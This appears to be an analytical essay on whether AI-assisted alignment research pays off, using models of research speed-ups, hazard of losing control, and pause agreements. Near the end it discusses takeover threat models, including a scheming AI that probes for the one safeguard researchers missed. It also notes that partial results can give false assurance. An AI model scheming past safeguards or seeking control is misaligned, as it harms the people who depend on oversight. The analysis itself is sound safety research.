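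All of these test ability. To estimate a from ability, someone has to measure how much faster research goes when people use the AI. Asking the researchers is unreliable. When METR criticised Anthropic's staff survey in May, one of its reasons was that its own earlier research had found it hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. OpenAI counts code and experiments, which measures activity rather than progress.

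The missing measurement is an estimate of both a and c in the same organisation over the same period. Combining a from one company with c from another would give a ratio that describes neither company, because the two may use different models and divide their computing power differently. Combining values from different months is almost as bad while models are improving so fast.

A company could run the comparison as an experiment. It would choose some capability projects and some alignment projects of all three kinds, then randomly assign each project to a team with AI or a team without it. Outside experts would later check which results held up. Suppose the alignment teams take 10 weeks per project with AI and 30 weeks without, and the experts reject half of the AI-assisted results and a quarter of the others. The alignment teams then produce a sound result every 20 weeks with AI and every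 40 weeks without, so a is 2, even though the teams with AI finished projects three times as fast. If AI made the capability teams three times as fast after the same correction, a/c would be about 0.67.

The checking would be new to the field. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent check of its central claim, though nine discussed their own limitations seriously. The sample is small and Navaie was the only rater, but if such checks are nearly that rare across the field, nobody can yet say how much of the research done without AI holds up either.

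Few companies would want to make good researchers work without AI for months, but they could give the second group last year's models instead. That would measure how much *a* has risen since then. The slower teams in the example would still take about seven months to finish, and the experts would then need more time, so on the shortest estimates of *T* the answer would come too late to use.

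## Whether a speed-up that does not close the gap is still worth having

Suppose a company ran such an experiment and learned that, with its AI, researchers would finish four of the remaining six years' worth of alignment work before dangerous capability arrives. The AI fails the relative threshold because a/c is smaller than W/D. On a strict reading of the threshold, an AI that leaves a third of the work undone is worth no more than one that leaves all of it undone.

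A speed-up that does not close the gap may still be worth having, for three reasons. Nobody knows W, the amount of work alignment requires, so an amount that looks too small may turn out to be enough. Unfinished work may already make each new system less dangerous. And researchers may find evidence that persuades people to slow down, which would give them more time to work on alignment.

### If nobody knows how much work is left

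Suppose W is equally likely to be 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 years. If researchers do three years' worth of work before dangerous capability arrives, they have a 40 percent chance of having done enough, because three years covers the two smallest values. If AI lets them do six years' worth, the chance rises to 60 percent. The average value of W is 6.2 years, so a company that planned around that average would conclude that six years' worth still falls short and that the AI makes no difference.

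In *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, Cotton-Barratt studies problems that people solve completely once they have put in a certain amount of work, and not at all before that. Someone who doesn't know the amount should still expect the chance of success to rise smoothly with effort. If even the order of magnitude is unclear, a reasonable approximation is that every doubling of effort adds the same chance of success. When the true difficulty lies somewhere between x and y, the chance that z years' worth of work is enough is then

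ln(z/x) / ln(y/x).

If the alignment research needed is between 1 and 16 years' worth, three years' worth has a 40 percent chance of being enough, six years' worth has a 65 percent chance, and twelve years' worth has a 90 percent chance. Each extra year adds less than the one before. Going from three years to four raises the chance by 10 percentage points, but going from twelve to thirteen raises it by only 3.

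So an AI can fail the relative threshold and still be well worth having, but it must pass an easier test. Equal speed-ups cancel out, so AI increases the work that researchers finish in time only if a is larger than c. If three years of capability progress remain and a is 1.5 while c is 1.6, researchers finish 2.8 years' worth of work instead of three, and their chance of success falls from 40 to 37 percent. Uncertainty about W therefore doesn't justify an AI that speeds up capabilities at least as much as alignment.

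The argument also assumes that the extra work addresses the right questions. Cotton-Barratt warns that one sub-question may account for nearly all of a problem's difficulty, in which case progress on the others hardly helps. If AI speeds up everything except one hard conceptual question, six years' worth of papers may bring that question no closer to an answer.

People may also be unable to tell whether they have done enough alignment work, whereas they would know if they had proved a theorem. In the example above, six years' worth of work is enough in three cases out of five, but the researchers may not know whether theirs is one of them. They would then have to choose between waiting, perhaps unnecessarily, and going ahead with a 40 percent chance that the work is unfinished.

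Cotton-Barratt treats a field with many separate problems as a different case. Researchers there solve some problems long before they reach the hardest ones. This helps with alignment only if the early solutions make AI systems safer while the rest remain unsolved.

### Risk that falls with every month of research

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, assumes in a series of 2026 papers that they do. The series includes *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models a company that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers.

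In the model, capability is a number, F, which is 0 when AI fully automates coding and 1 when AI dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, the company gets from 0 to 1 in 18 months, with 50 percent of its computing power going to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers.

The catastrophe is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Its hazard, λ, is roughly the chance per month that it happens, given that it hasn't happened yet:

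λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S).

- h(F) is the risk per month of having a system of capability F in use. It builds up with time, even if development has stopped, because the system keeps getting chances to act against its developers' intentions.
- k(F) is the risk per unit of capability gained, which comes from training stronger systems. Multiplying it by dF/dt, the speed of progress, turns it into a risk per month. Before counting safety knowledge, a given gain in capability carries the same total risk of this kind whether it takes a month or a year.
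- S is the stock of safety knowledge, which scales both kinds of risk down. Adding 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) to S halves the hazard at every later moment.

If H is the hazard added up over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A hazard of 1 percent a month for a year gives an H of 0.12 and a probability of 11 percent. A probability of 75 percent corresponds to an H of 1.39. Halving that H lowers the probability to 50 percent, halving it again to 29 percent, and a third time to 16 percent. The company's risk therefore falls gradually as more work is done, with no threshold at which it becomes safe, and even a small amount of work helps.

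In this model, slowing down adds risk by keeping each system in use for longer, but it also gives researchers more time to build up knowledge before the more dangerous systems arrive. If safety research taught them nothing, a slower pace would only add risk.

Gan then moves computing power from customers to safety. Capability research keeps its 50 percent, so every level of capability arrives on the same date as before and T doesn't change. The safety share rises from 5 percent to a constant 14.8 percent, and customers lose 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received over the 18 months. Knowledge grows only 36 percent faster, because safety research has diminishing returns to computing power, but the probability of catastrophe still falls from 75 to 58 percent.

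If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent, spending the same budget early lowers it to 51 percent. If the probability at full speed is 25 percent, the same budget lowers it to 14 percent. In the best schedule Gan found, safety starts with more than a third of all computing power and is back at 5 percent by around month 15, when capability is halfway up the scale. Spending early helps because safety knowledge protects people at every later stage, and three quarters of the danger comes after that halfway point.

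An AI that made safety research 36 percent faster without speeding up capability research would have the same effect as the constant increase. That speed-up is very small by the standards of any fixed threshold, yet it prevents about one catastrophe in four. Even the best schedule leaves catastrophe more likely than not, and extra time reduces the risk far more. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, requiring three racing companies to put 25 percent of their computing power into safety lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 54 percent. A common limit on capability research, which extends the 18 months to 69, lowers it to 4 percent.

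### Where these numbers come from

The 18 months and the 75 percent come from Lifland and colleagues, who gave them "for the sake of example" and said they were highly uncertain. They also supposed that a regime of strict outside risk assessments could lower the risk to around 40 percent. Gan treats that regime as a 12-month pause at the start. For the pause to lower the risk that much, he calculates, a month of research at the normal safety share must remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard, which halves the hazard about every eight months.

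Gan admits that nobody has measured the most important number in the model. Its value is one group's guess about regulation, converted into a rate of research progress. The model also assumes, through the factor e^(−S), that partial work lowers risk, so it can't be used as evidence that it does. It can still show how much follows if the assumption is true, and how much depends on the details.

The benefit depends a lot on how much a month of research achieves. If it achieved a tenth as much and the risk at full speed were still 75 percent, Gan's formulas imply that the constant increase in safety research would lower the risk only to about 73 percent. The results also assume that knowledge from today's systems works just as well on much stronger ones. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a year's pause at the start, with the freed computing power going to safety, lowers the probability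 of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent. If half the knowledge loses its value by the time capability reaches the top of the scale, the same pause lowers it only to about 31 percent.

The model also includes no danger after AI dominates top experts, on the assumption that such an AI, if still under control, can help align its successors. When Gan tried a version in which the danger continues, a constant allocation with the same 11.5 percent budget left the probability of catastrophe above 99 percent.

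Gan's timing results conflict with the case for a late slowdown. In his baseline, a pause of a few weeks lowers total risk if it comes early but raises it after about month 16, when the system in use is already dangerous and new knowledge can prevent little of the remaining risk. Carlsmith and others want to save most of the delay for later because they expect AI to make safety research much faster by then, while Gan's baseline holds research productivity constant. When he lets productivity triple over the period, the best time for a year's pause is still the beginning. It moves to about month 9 only if half of the early knowledge also loses its value.

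A threshold returns to this smooth model once somebody sets a limit on acceptable risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* considers a ceiling of about 5 percent a month for the whole industry. Without any safety knowledge, the hazard from simply using the final system would be about 57 times that, so researchers would have to halve it almost six times. At the assumed productivity, this would take at least 17 months even if all computing power went to safety. W is then the work needed to get below the ceiling. An AI that helped researchers achieve only three of the six halvings would not justify going ahead. But if a company went ahead anyway, the final system would be about one-eighth as dangerous as it would have been without those three halvings.

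### Research that gains time

Alignment research can also help without solving any part of the problem. Carlsmith argues that automated research would still be useful even if neither people nor AI at the level of top experts could work out how to build superintelligence safely, because it can produce evidence of this and so motivate people to respond. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* makes a similar argument using Olah's scale. Clear evidence that alignment lies near the impossible end would be "a smoking gun proof" that enforcing a pause is the only rational course.

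Showing that a system is dangerous may take far less work than making it safe. One reproducible failure is enough to show that a safety method is unreliable, whereas a convincing case for safety has to cover every situation that matters. Suppose ten years' worth of alignment research remains, AI makes that research four times as fast, and dangerous capability is nine months away. Researchers will complete only three years' worth in that time, but a two-year pause would let them do eight more, which is enough to finish. If their findings raise the chance of such a pause from 10 to 25 percent, they also raise the chance of finishing by 15 percentage points.

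Safety research might also help a pause last. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries that stop advancing capabilities together. Both keep acquiring chips, so a secret project could catch up with the frozen frontier faster and faster. In Gan's example, the trailing country would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, but less than six months two years later. With less warning, the countries need more monitoring to deter cheating. Under the costs and benefits he assumes, the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to them after about 19 months. If both countries commit to matching safety research and can verify it, the agreement holds for about 25 months, because the research makes cooperation more valuable and cheating less tempting. At four times the normal pace, researchers would do more than two years' worth of work in the extra months.

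These effects depend on how governments and companies react, which is hard to predict. Amodei gave two reasons in September for slowing down, and neither was a finding of alignment research. Visible progress on alignment could also have the opposite effect by making people feel that the problem is under control. Carlsmith lists complacency, and distraction from efforts to restrain development, among the risks of using AI for safety work.

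### If one failure is final

People who hold the strict view reply that alignment gets only one real test. Carlsmith (2024), in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, ties this idea to the first point, if there is one, at which AI systems could take control from humanity if they tried (a "decisive strategic advantage"). People can learn from failures before that point, but perhaps not from one after it.

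*Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* compares this to space probes. Mars Observer, which cost $813 million, launched in 1992, eight years after its approval. It fell silent after 330 days of flight, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Investigators' best guess was that a valve had leaked fuel and oxidiser vapours into the feed lines during the flight, and that these exploded when the engine restarted. Nobody could reach the probe to repair it, so one failure was enough to lose the mission, however well the other parts had worked.

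The probe example shows why a failure that can't be undone is so serious, but it doesn't show that partial work is worthless. Checking half the valves on a probe still makes it more likely to arrive. The catastrophe in Gan's models can't be undone either, and every month of research still makes it less likely. The strict view holds only if the risk stays high until nearly all the work is done.

The next table uses invented numbers to show how much depends on the way alignment work reduces risk. In each column, the risk of catastrophe is 75 percent if nobody does any of the work. In the first, each quarter of the work halves the remaining hazard, as in Gan's models. In the second, there are four separate dangers of equal size, and each quarter of the work removes one. In the third, the risk stays at 75 percent until all four problems are solved.

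| Share of the work done | Each quarter halves the hazard | Each quarter removes one of four dangers | Any unsolved problem is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| One quarter | 50% | 65% | 75% |
| Half | 29% | 50% | 75% |
| Three quarters | 16% | 29% | 75% |
| All | 8% | 0% | 0% |

An AI that gets researchers halfway is extremely valuable in the first column, valuable in the second and useless in the third. Its value therefore depends on whether an unsolved problem adds one more chance of catastrophe or is nearly enough to cause one by itself.

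Accidents fit the first two columns better. Valve failures aren't timed to do the most damage, so fewer faults mean fewer disasters. A scheming AI could look for a weakness that researchers had missed, so closing three of the four ways past its safeguards might only send it to the fourth. Each additional safeguard probably helps against a system that makes mistakes or schemes clumsily, but the third column is much more plausible for a superintelligence that wants to take control. Partial work is therefore likely to be most useful on the earliest systems, which are also the ones developers can still learn from, as Leike hopes to do.

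Another argument for the strict view, which does not depend on the table, is that partial progress can make developers more willing to use a dangerous system. Suppose a company has a new system that would have a 40 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if used, and there is a 50 percent chance that the company will use it. The overall risk is 20 percent. Partial alignment work lowers the danger of using the system to 30 percent, but it also produces a reassuring safety assessment that makes the company 90 percent likely to use it. The overall risk rises to 27 percent. The work would have lowered the overall risk only if the chance of use had stayed below 67 percent.

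In this way, the misleading assessments that Bowkis and colleagues warn about could make honest partial work harmful. Gan's models omit this effect because the company in them follows a fixed allocation of computing power, however safe its systems look.

Automated researchers' results so far could easily give this kind of reassurance, because they cover only failures that benchmarks or auditing tools can measure. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), another account of Anthropic's August experiment, adds that researchers have to choose new benchmark questions for stronger models as the old ones become too easy. If a company reported only the rising scores, its report would be true, but outsiders could easily think it covered the whole alignment problem.

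Partial results are still worth having even though they can give false assurance, but they need to be reported carefully. The same research can make a company more or less willing to go ahead, depending on whether the researchers also look for failures and publish them.

### Whether present research adds or multiplies

If AI will eventually do most of the alignment work, it is less clear what researchers gain by doing some of it now. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, a forum post, describes two models. In the additive model, alignment takes a certain amount of research, people do some of it, AI does more, and only the total matters. In the multiplicative model, people increasingly direct and judge research that AI carries out, so how much useful work they get from it depends on how well they understand the subject.

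Suppose researchers do one year's worth of work now and AI later does five, for a total of six. If the effects add, a second year's worth of work now raises the total to seven. If they multiply, so that each year's worth of understanding lets people get five years' worth of good research from AI, the total doubles to twelve. If W is between 1 and 16 years, Cotton-Barratt's formula gives a 65 percent chance of having done enough with six years' worth of work, 70 percent with seven, and 90 percent with twelve.

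A commenter on the post accepts that people's ability to supervise AI may be the bottleneck, but would rather work on general methods of overseeing AI, such as monitoring its reasoning or having systems debate each other, than study a particular problem in order to supervise AI's work on it better. The commenter argues that general methods would let people use stronger models at the same risk and would benefit everyone's research. The post's author replies that nobody knows how to measure that risk, since experts' estimates of the chance of doom range from 0.0001 to 99 percent, and that measuring it properly would take the kind of basic progress the commenter wants to put off. The commenter thinks experts would disagree much less about one particular model in one particular use.

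Another commenter finds AI useful only for questions they can almost answer already, because otherwise they can't quickly recognise a wrong answer. This fits the multiplicative model and suggests that better AI could do harm if used by people who can't judge its work.

Anthropic's August experiment gives mixed evidence about how much human understanding matters. New human ideas didn't add to the agents' progress, but the agents did worse in the one run without a survey of published research, so people's earlier written work may have helped. The agents could also use a score to check whether a method worked, so they didn't need a person's judgment. Human understanding should matter more in conceptual research, where someone has to judge whether an argument is good.

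AI that does only part of the research could also speed up later work. Carlsmith wants automated researchers to do a great deal of experimental work, partly to test and improve the methods people use to judge AI's research. He then wants to use those methods to automate the conceptual work safely. An AI that speeds up only experiments may therefore leave most of *W* untouched at first and still raise *a* for later work.

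Under the additive model, researchers have little reason to hurry, since AI will soon do the same work faster. Under the multiplicative model, what they learn before AI takes over most of the work is worth more than anything they learn afterwards, and if T is only a year or two, they have little time left to learn it. One commenter would spend that time on three kinds of problem. The first kind, such as oversight, has to be solved by people before they can use AI research safely. The second kind, such as conceptual questions and policy, will stay hard to speed up. The third kind could be turned by a few years of human effort into problems that AI can work on quickly, and the commenter's example is the theoretical work of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Christiano founded.
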